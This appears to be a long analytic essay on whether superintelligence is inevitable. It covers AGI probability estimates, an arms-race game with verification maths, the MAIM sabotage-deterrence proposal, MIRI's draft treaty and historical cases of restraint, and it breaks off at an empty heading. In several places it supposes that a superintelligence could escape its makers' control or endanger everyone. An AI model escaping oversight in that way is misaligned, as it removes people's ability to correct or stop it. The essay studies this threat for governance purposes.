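Today's AI is mixed in this way. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), researchers gave human scientists and AI systems the variables and planned analyses of several studies and asked them to propose theories and predict the results. Expert judges who didn't know which theories came from AI preferred the AI's on average, and the AI's predictions fit the data better on two of the four tasks. The humans were more likely to keep their original theory after seeing the results, even though the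 results were less likely to support it. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they reviewed useful.

There is no good answer to whether such a system is smarter than a scientist. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautions that a capable system may fail at something obvious without lacking general intelligence, and that success at one kind of task is not evidence of broad ability. The Riemann hypothesis proof is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon surpass the best diplomats.

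Kelly also predicted that no single AI will ever do everything better than people, a claim that events could refute. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose machine can't match specialized ones. But a machine could outperform people at everything without matching specialized machines, just as an adult decathlete who loses to an adult sprinter will still easily beat the best eight-year-old sprinters and high jumpers. A company could also combine many specialized models into one system. Kelly may turn out to be right, but trade-offs alone don't prove his claim.

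François Chollet, an AI researcher, accepts that intelligence can be compared but thinks it has a ceiling. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value. He likens improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference. This is plausible, but the argument depends on how close humans already are to the ceiling. At tic-tac-toe, a sensible adult already plays perfectly, so no machine can do better. At chess, people were far from the limit, and programs now easily beat the world champion. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without settling it, which suggests that they were not near the limit in mathematics either. Even a machine with the same ceiling as a human could think faster and run as a million copies.

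In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a civilization, so a brilliant mind on its own achieves little. But an AI company's models can use the same libraries, software and, increasingly, laboratories as human researchers. Chollet's point is strongest where progress has to wait for slow experiments. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he also argues that language models reapply memorized functions and don't really learn new skills. If that is still true, doing so can take a machine much further than most people expected.

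### Ten steps and a 0.4 percent chance

Some skeptics accept that AGI is possible but argue that too many things must go right for it to arrive soon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the most careful version of this argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Both thought AGI likely in the long run, and Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They give each step needed to get there a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

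| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
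| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 0.40% |

A common objection is that the steps depend on one another. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance but the same breakthrough would achieve both, the chance of both is 50 percent, not 25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this, so each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. They put the chance of enough chips, for example, well above what they would have said without that assumption. Multiplying these probabilities is valid, but small errors in them can greatly change the result. Raising the probability of each of ten steps from 70 to 80 percent raises the result from 2.8 to 10.7 percent. It is also hard to fully imagine a world that already has cheap AGI and capable robots, where investors would be desperate to build chip factories and AI could help design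 them.

Another objection is that some routes may skip a step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose steps general enough to cover almost any route. That is reasonable for their definition but not for superintelligence, which could exist in a single data center, at enormous cost and without robots. Removing the robot requirement alone raises the result only from 0.4 to 0.67 percent. Removing the limit on cost and the mass production of chips as well raises it to 9 percent.

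That 9 percent is the product of a 24 percent chance that the software works and a 38 percent chance that nothing derails it. In the earlier formula these are roughly f and e, with h (the chance of success despite interference) set to zero. The estimates are for human-level software, and superintelligence is harder to achieve. But they show how much of the original pessimism comes from requiring AI to be cheap and widespread.

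The results of 2026 bear mainly on the first three steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would learn quickly, because people acquire many skills through years of trial and error. AI has largely avoided this difficulty in mathematics and programming by practicing on problems that a computer can grade, but it has not done so in surgery or management. Their cost estimate starts from the human brain, which they think performs at least 10^20 operations a second. A single copy of a current model runs on far less computing power than that, so the brain is probably a poor guide to the cost of at least some expert work.

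If we raise the first two steps to 90 percent each and the third to 60 percent, the result is about 5 percent. Even if all three were certain, the other seven steps would keep the result near 10 percent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence about robots, chip factories or wars.

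## The argument that competition rules out stopping

None of the impossibility arguments shows that superintelligence cannot be built, so whether it is inevitable depends largely on whether people could stop trying to build it. The best argument that they could not is that anyone who stopped would only give a competitor the lead. This is a strong reason to doubt that one company or country would stop alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the United States and China would stop together, because few others could soon take their place and each could check much of what the other was doing.

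### The premises

The argument, which Vinge sketched in the 1990s, runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage.
3. Several rivals are able to build it.
4. None of them can trust the others to hold back.
5. So someone will build it.

The conclusion gets some support from a more general idea about technology, the "technological completion conjecture" that Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, if scientific and technological work never effectively ceases. Funding decisions affect only the order in which they obtain these capabilities. If people neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress may make the neglected route easy enough to need only a tiny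 effort.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such bans eventually fail would be circular. The conjecture also has no time limit, so even if it is true, it supports only the claim that someone will build superintelligence eventually.

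Competition is a reason to expect superintelligence sooner. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in a 2015 paper on technological determinism that military and economic competition can force societies onto a fixed technological path. A society that rejects a useful weapon or machine loses wars and markets to those that adopt it, so it must copy its rivals or collapse. Dafoe thinks this determinism depends on scale. A single town or company may have plenty of choice about a technology even if, over centuries, whole societies have very little.

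Dafoe's mechanism favors technologies that benefit whoever adopts them, as gunpowder did. If the first superintelligence escaped its makers' control, building it would be a disadvantage, and a government that knew this would have no competitive reason to want it. But the government would have to know in advance, because societies normally learn such lessons by watching others choose badly and be ruined, and an uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no survivors to learn from the mistake.

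The second premise is also uncertain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the usual reasons for it. If an AI could do research at 100 times the pace of a human, 10,000 copies of it could work at once. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A country that far ahead might learn to find every enemy submarine or shoot down every missile, and would then no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation. If progress stayed gradual, a lead of a few months would be worth much less, and a rival with nuclear weapons could still defend itself. But a race could start even then, because leaders only have to believe that a lead would be decisive.

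### The race as a game

In this example, two countries must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each number is the value of an outcome to the country making the choice.

| | The other side holds | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

If the other side holds, a country gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by holding. If the other side races, the country gets 1 by racing instead of 0 by holding. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say that nobody can stop usually have something like it in mind.

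The 4 assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Suppose instead that a country racing alone has an even chance of losing control and getting nothing, so that racing alone is worth only 2. Let p be the chance that the other side holds. Then

Value of holding = 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Value of racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding is better than racing when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above 50 percent. At 70 percent, holding is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7. At 30 percent, holding is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3. So two countries with the same interests could race or hold, depending on how much each trusts the other.

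Racing is no longer always the best choice once racing alone is worth less than 3. How high the risk of losing control must be for that depends on how much worse losing control is than losing the race. If losing control counts as 0, the same as defeat, the risk must be above 25 percent. If it counts as −20, because it might kill everyone, a risk of a little over 4 percent is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

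In *On Inevitability*, Borretti answers the prisoner's dilemma by saying that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese. That is plausible, but each government would also have to believe that the other had understood and would act on it. People who take the danger seriously already race because they expect others to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Musk has given this as his reason for taking part. His expectation corresponds to a low value of p in the game.

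### What verification changes

Inspections can raise p. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2 and that each country sees only a 40 percent chance that the other is holding. Holding is then worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race. Now suppose that inspectors would catch a racing country 80 percent of the time and would never accuse an innocent one. If they find nothing, the chance that the other side is holding rises to

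0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.77

Holding is now worth 2.3 and racing about 1.8. Both countries want the same things as before, but they know more.

Inspections can help even in the original game, where racing alone is worth 4. Suppose each country promises to hold unless it catches the other racing, in which case it will race too and both will end up with 1. If d is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d. That is less than the 3 from holding together whenever d is above one third, so inspectors could be far from perfect and still deter cheating. They would have to catch it early, though, since a cheat with a long head start might win anyway.

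This is why Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether countries can verify it. It is also less likely that every country will hold back when more countries are involved. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all do is 81 percent with two rivals and 35 percent with ten.

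### How many rivals there are

Borretti counts only two countries in the race, the United States and China, and regards even Europe as irrelevant. Getting the American and Chinese governments to agree is harder than dealing with competition between companies in the same country, which don't need to trust one another if their government can bind them all by law.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. As MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.) A new competitor could hire good researchers within months, but it could not secretly copy that supply chain.

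China is building AI data centers but is still a long way behind the United States in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites is a crude way to compare two countries, but the gap is very large.

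The gap between models is much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. This is the best evidence for the third premise, because it shows that a company with fewer chips can stay close to the leaders. It doesn't show that the company could lead, because followers can learn from what the leaders publish and sell. If the leaders stopped, a follower might need far longer than three months to pass the point where they stopped.

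Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't restrain anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. A pause by one country would therefore achieve very little, while a joint pause would buy more time but would eventually have to be enforced on everyone else.

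### Falling training costs

Training may not stay concentrated in the largest data centers, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues estimate that it falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 operations in five years and 1.7 × 10^21 in ten. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centers would soon miss dangerous training elsewhere. If the trend went on long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

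Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A December 2025 blog post by MIRI suggests that the computing needed to catch up with an existing model might be falling by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, the 243-fold saving would take about 16 months.

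These figures describe the cost of matching an existing model. Nobody knows what the first superintelligence would cost, and training costs would surely fall more slowly if governments restricted the chips that researchers use for experiments. Even so, the trend suggests a concrete way Bostrom's conjecture could hold, because general progress could make superintelligence so cheap that a small group could build it despite a ban.

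Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, along with the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett warns that the point of no return may be impossible to recognize, and so recommends acting early. If governments lost that ability, h in the earlier formula (the chance that someone succeeds despite restraint) would rise toward f, so the claim that "nobody can stop it" could be false in 2026 but true in 2040.

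### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries could deter one another from building superintelligence, even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a country that expected sabotage would have less reason to start.

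Their proposed ladder of escalation begins with espionage. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, comes next, followed by open cyberattacks on a data center or its power plant. Missile strikes on data centers are near the top, and the last step is a wider conflict. In the game, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If it succeeds with probability s and leaves the racing country with 1, racing alone has an expected value of 4 − 3s, so holding is the better reply to a rival that holds when s is above one third.

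Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such attacks would be hard to prevent. Nobody can currently protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. To reduce the risk of war, they want countries to agree on the ladder in advance, put data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

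The most serious objection is that such threats could start the war they are supposed to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. It also argues that deterrence would slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this second point, since they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

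Deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke an attack. Nuclear war begins with an unmistakable act, but AI improves a little every month, in data centers that also serve ordinary customers. Secrecy makes the trigger even harder to identify. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because the victim may mistake it for an ordinary failed training run, but sabotage won't deter a country that doesn't know it happened.

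"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but events since its publication give little support to this. Anthropic has told investors that it is pursuing recursive self-improvement, the kind of project that rivals are supposed to disable under MAIM, and there is no public sign that any government has tried to disable it. Perhaps any sabotage has been secret, perhaps China doesn't yet believe that Anthropic will succeed, or perhaps China wouldn't attack American companies even if it believed this.

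### MIRI's draft treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would carry on in secret. Scher and colleagues try to meet this objection with a draft treaty that relies on inspections and the threat of force. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later.

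The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations for its R1 model of January 2025, so repeating that run would be illegal, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two to five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small unmonitored cluster would not be much use for breaking the ban.

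Verification would have several parts:

- **Finding existing chips.** Governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and reports from whistleblowers.
- **Tracking new chips.** Inspectors would monitor the few factories that make them.
- **Checking what chips do.** Inspectors would have physical access to data centers, at least until engineers had developed tamper-resistant devices that could tell training from ordinary use.
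- **Approving training.** Developers would hand over their code and a description of their data, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree to the run.
- **Restricting research.** Governments would ban work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and would interview the researchers able to do it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

A country that broke the rules could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. Like MAIM, the treaty would therefore ultimately rely on the threat of force, but it would state in advance what is forbidden.

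Some of this technology does not exist yet. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival countries could quickly add to existing data centers, but it is untested. The treaty's decision process also has a weakness. According to MIRI, a council initially made up of the United States and China would approve short-notice inspections by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own spies, and a refusal would be suspicious, but p would rise less than with automatic inspections.

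A country could also leave the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not pursue superintelligence, but a government that had decided to race might ignore both duties. Scher and colleagues admit that letting countries keep their chips makes it easier for one to break out quickly. If everyone dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but fewer governments would sign.

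Critics also worry that a government could abuse the power to inspect computers and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, the world would accept decades of surveillance and give up useful AI long before the danger was near.

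The most obvious objection is that governments don't want such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. If so, the obstacle is leaders' beliefs, which can change faster than supply chains, rather than the structure of the race.

AI progress has also weakened the proposal. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, and they wanted to stop before AI could automate AI research. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. Under a ban on large training runs, people could still use such models to look for training methods that need less computing power, so inspectors would now have to monitor how people use existing AI as well as what they train.

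## Technologies that were held back or abandoned

A treaty like MIRI's would require governments and companies to give up something they badly want. People have held back several valuable technologies for decades, which shows that possible technologies don't always get built. But those who held back usually had less to gain than the builders of superintelligence expect. Most of these restraints could also work despite occasional cheating, whereas a ban on superintelligence might not.

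### Inventions made more than once

The best historical evidence that technologies are inevitable is that different people keep inventing the same things. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers found sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly uses such cases to argue that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in roughly the same order.

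A list of examples can't show how common this is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure it. In one, Hill and Stein found that more than one team had independently worked on about 2.9 percent of the proteins in a large database of structures. If an idea that one scientist drops has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of being published by another, it will more likely than not stay unpublished for twenty years. But scientists concentrate on problems they know to be important. If the chance for those is 10 percent a year, only 12 percent of them will go unsolved for twenty years.

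Isolation also makes research diverge. American and Soviet mathematicians had little contact during the Cold War, and each side developed whole areas that the other barely knew. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. This counts against Kelly's claim more for the details of science than for its main results.

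People in AI know that superintelligence would be important, so losing one inventor or laboratory would probably not prevent it. But nobody was trying to stop Bell and Gray from inventing the telephone, so their case doesn't show whether an organized refusal to build a technology can work. The sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and many investigators are working on the problem. A ban can greatly reduce the number of investigators, even though it does little about the knowledge.

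Suppose that thirty equally good teams together have a 10 percent chance of solving a problem each year, which gives them an 88 percent chance of solving it within twenty years. If a ban stops twenty-nine of them and the last continues in secret at the same pace, the chance falls to about 7 percent. A secret government project might be much better than the average team, so 7 percent could be far too low for superintelligence. Even so, success looked inevitable because there were so many independent attempts, and a ban would remove most of them.

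### How Grace and AI Impacts found their cases

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people think. Grace, who also leads the AI Impacts surveys, listed ten areas in which worries about safety or ethics seemed to have drastically slowed something valuable, including fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace presents the list as guesses, not the result of a systematic search.

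Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for a long time even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts then began to study individual cases through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then choose a promising one to investigate. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also names about a dozen plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, such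 as airships and the use of nuclear explosives in construction.

Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles that reflect sunlight. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the experiments needed before it could be used. Even publishing papers about it was taboo before 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation*. That year Paul Crutzen, a very influential climate scientist, published one anyway, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small scientific community can therefore hold back a young field, though one respected member may be able to end the restraint.

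### Nuclear weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although most experts in the early 1960s thought the weapons would spread widely. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so. This was already doubtful, since two British analysts estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build one since 1957. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s.

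*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons. Early forecasts predicted too many nuclear states, partly because forecasters focused on which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. But they sometimes underestimated how quickly a determined country could build one. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

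Countries held back from nuclear weapons for several reasons, and concern for humanity was often not the main one. Sweden and Switzerland stopped early because of the cost, former Air Force Secretary Thomas Reed said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud emphasizes security guarantees from the superpowers, export controls, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing norm against having the bomb. South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them.

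Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and then violated it with secret nuclear programs, but only North Korea built a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not violate the treaty when they built theirs.

Nuclear non-proliferation is the best example of restraint on a technology of great military value, but it began after several countries already had the weapon. Nobody persuaded the United States or the Soviet Union not to build the first ones, and the two still had 57,000 between them at the end of the Cold War. A ban on superintelligence would be harder in this respect, because it would have to restrain the leaders as well as the countries behind them. But superintelligence hasn't been invented yet, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that it is much easier to prevent an invention than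 to stop the spread of one whose design already exists.

### Nuclear power

Rich democracies have turned down nuclear power even though it is useful. In 1964 a California utility canceled a planned reactor at Bodega Bay after local opposition. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to close all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and shut the last ones in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that countries lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by giving up nuclear power.

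Korzekwa notes that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but give them little credit for approving something that goes well, so regulators had little reason to be lenient with nuclear power. By his account, safety rules made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Engineers who built fewer plants also learned less about how to build them cheaply, which discouraged further building. Until about 1970, the cost of new plants fell with each doubling of total capacity, but after that it rose.

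Borretti's claim in *On Inevitability* that nuclear power is "effectively illegal everywhere" is greatly exaggerated. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, and China is building dozens. Some countries stopped, others slowed down and others carried on. Each country could decide for itself, so none needed to build reactors secretly, and a secret commercial power station would be hard to run anyway. Leaving the decision to each country would not work for superintelligence if a single country could endanger all the others.

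### Human cloning and gene editing

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries soon banned human cloning, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a human is probably possible, but nobody has credibly claimed to have done it. This restraint has lasted under little pressure, because few people want a clone and most cloned animal embryos die, which makes an attempt hard to defend.

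Editing the genes of embryos is tempting because it might prevent disease in a child and all of that child's descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child was born from his experiment, but no other scientist has since announced the birth of a gene-edited child.

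Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic enhancement, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. This restraint may not last much longer, since American startups began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, was easy to catch because he wanted credit and so had to reveal his result, but a government that wants a military advantage has good reason to hide its work.

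### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969. His advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that developing them further would mostly help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans them completely but included no inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program, has said he believed the Americans were cheating too until he visited their old sites in 1991.

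The United States complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union violated it for two decades, which shows that a promise is worth little without a way to verify it. The United States survived the violations because it had nuclear weapons and because the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in war. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, a country that violated a ban for that long could overpower the countries that complied.

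### Supersonic airliners

In 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, and in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Nobody broke the ban, since a sonic boom is very hard to hide. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last passenger flight was in 2003. The Soviet equivalent carried passengers for less than a year.

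High costs probably did more to end supersonic travel than the US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and few people would pay the fares. Its retirement is therefore weak evidence for restraint, though it shows that a technology can work and still disappear. Supersonic travel may come back. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test plane, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban.

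### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that "mirror bacteria" could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The proteins in all known living things are built mainly from "left-handed" amino acids, while those in a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. Immune systems recognize molecules by shape, so they might fail to detect it. It could also escape the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror life themselves, urged researchers not to create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe.

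Nobody is known to have defied the scientists who opposed creating mirror bacteria, but those scientists thought the bacteria were at least ten years away, so this restraint has hardly been tested. Researchers also have little to gain from breaking it, because the most promising medical uses need only mirror molecules, which the scientists did not want to ban. The case matters because an argument persuaded researchers to change course before any disaster and before the organism existed. Mirror bacteria would also have endangered those researchers as much as everyone else, as many people believe superintelligence would endanger its developers.

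### How superintelligence compares

| Feature | In the six cases | Superintelligence | Favors restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for bombs and reactors, low for editing an embryo | Hundreds of billions of dollars, though the cost of a given ability is falling | Yes, for now |
| Visibility | High for reactors and airliners, low for germ laboratories | Data centers are easy to find, but what they compute is not | Partly |
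| Military value | Very high for nuclear weapons, low for most of the others | Possibly decisive | No |
| Commercial value | Mostly modest, or hard for one company to capture | Enormous, and AI companies already earn a lot | No |
| Capable actors | Dozens of countries for nuclear weapons | Two countries and a few companies | Yes |
| Clarity of harm | Very clear after Hiroshima and Chernobyl, argued in advance for mirror bacteria | Disputed, and nobody has seen it happen | No |

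The features in the table are not equally important. The small number of capable actors and their need for many chips are real advantages. Robichaud compares computing power to enriched uranium and plutonium, the scarce materials that inspectors watch. The comparison is imperfect because, as Korzekwa notes, an inspector can soon recognize a nuclear power plant under construction, while a data center training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

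AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a good criticism of applying nuclear-style controls to all AI, since systems such as spam filters don't need international inspection. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because only a few very large projects are close to attempting it.

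The lack of visible harm from AI makes the technology much harder to hold back. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and horror at Hiroshima helped create the norm against nuclear weapons. Many thousands of people have also built careers on AI, so a few prestigious scientists could no longer steer the field as they did with geoengineering when it was young.

A ban on superintelligence might also have to work much better than the others did. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most of them removes most of the risk. Korzekwa warns, however, that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. A ban on superintelligence might therefore fail if even one developer succeeded in building it, whereas the norm against editing embryos survived after He Jiankui broke it.

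### Cases chosen in advance

AI Impacts looked specifically for examples of restraint, so its list can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. Similarly, Ogburn and Thomas's list can't show how often people duplicate an invention. AI Impacts may also have missed cases of restraint, because technologies that nobody built are easy to forget.

The old nuclear forecasts partly avoid this problem because they listed countries before anyone knew which would build the bomb. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara listed eight countries that might get it within a decade. China and Israel did. India tested one a year after the deadline, and South Africa built its weapons later and then gave them up. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never built any.

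In 1966 Leonard Beaton, one of the two analysts who had written about Canada, made a much longer list. Yusuf reports that it named eight countries that might go nuclear between 1975 and 1985 and sixteen more that might follow by 1995. Of those 24, only Pakistan and South Africa went nuclear. Beaton and McNamara were describing what might happen, so they were not simply wrong, but most countries that seemed able to build the bomb chose not to. A list made in advance is much better evidence of this restraint than a list of successes picked afterwards. However, it covers only one technology, and countries that would not have been the first to have it.

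### Larger gains

None of these technologies offered as much as superintelligence might. Geoengineering comes closest, but no company could charge the whole world for cooling the climate. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A reader commenting on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that politicians will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later.

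This is largely right, so the historical cases can't show that restraint would work for superintelligence. But, as in the race between countries, superintelligence should appeal only to those who expect to control it. Grace argues that nobody would have an economic reason to build an AI that was sure to ruin them. Many of today's developers do not think the danger is that great.

### Decades and centuries

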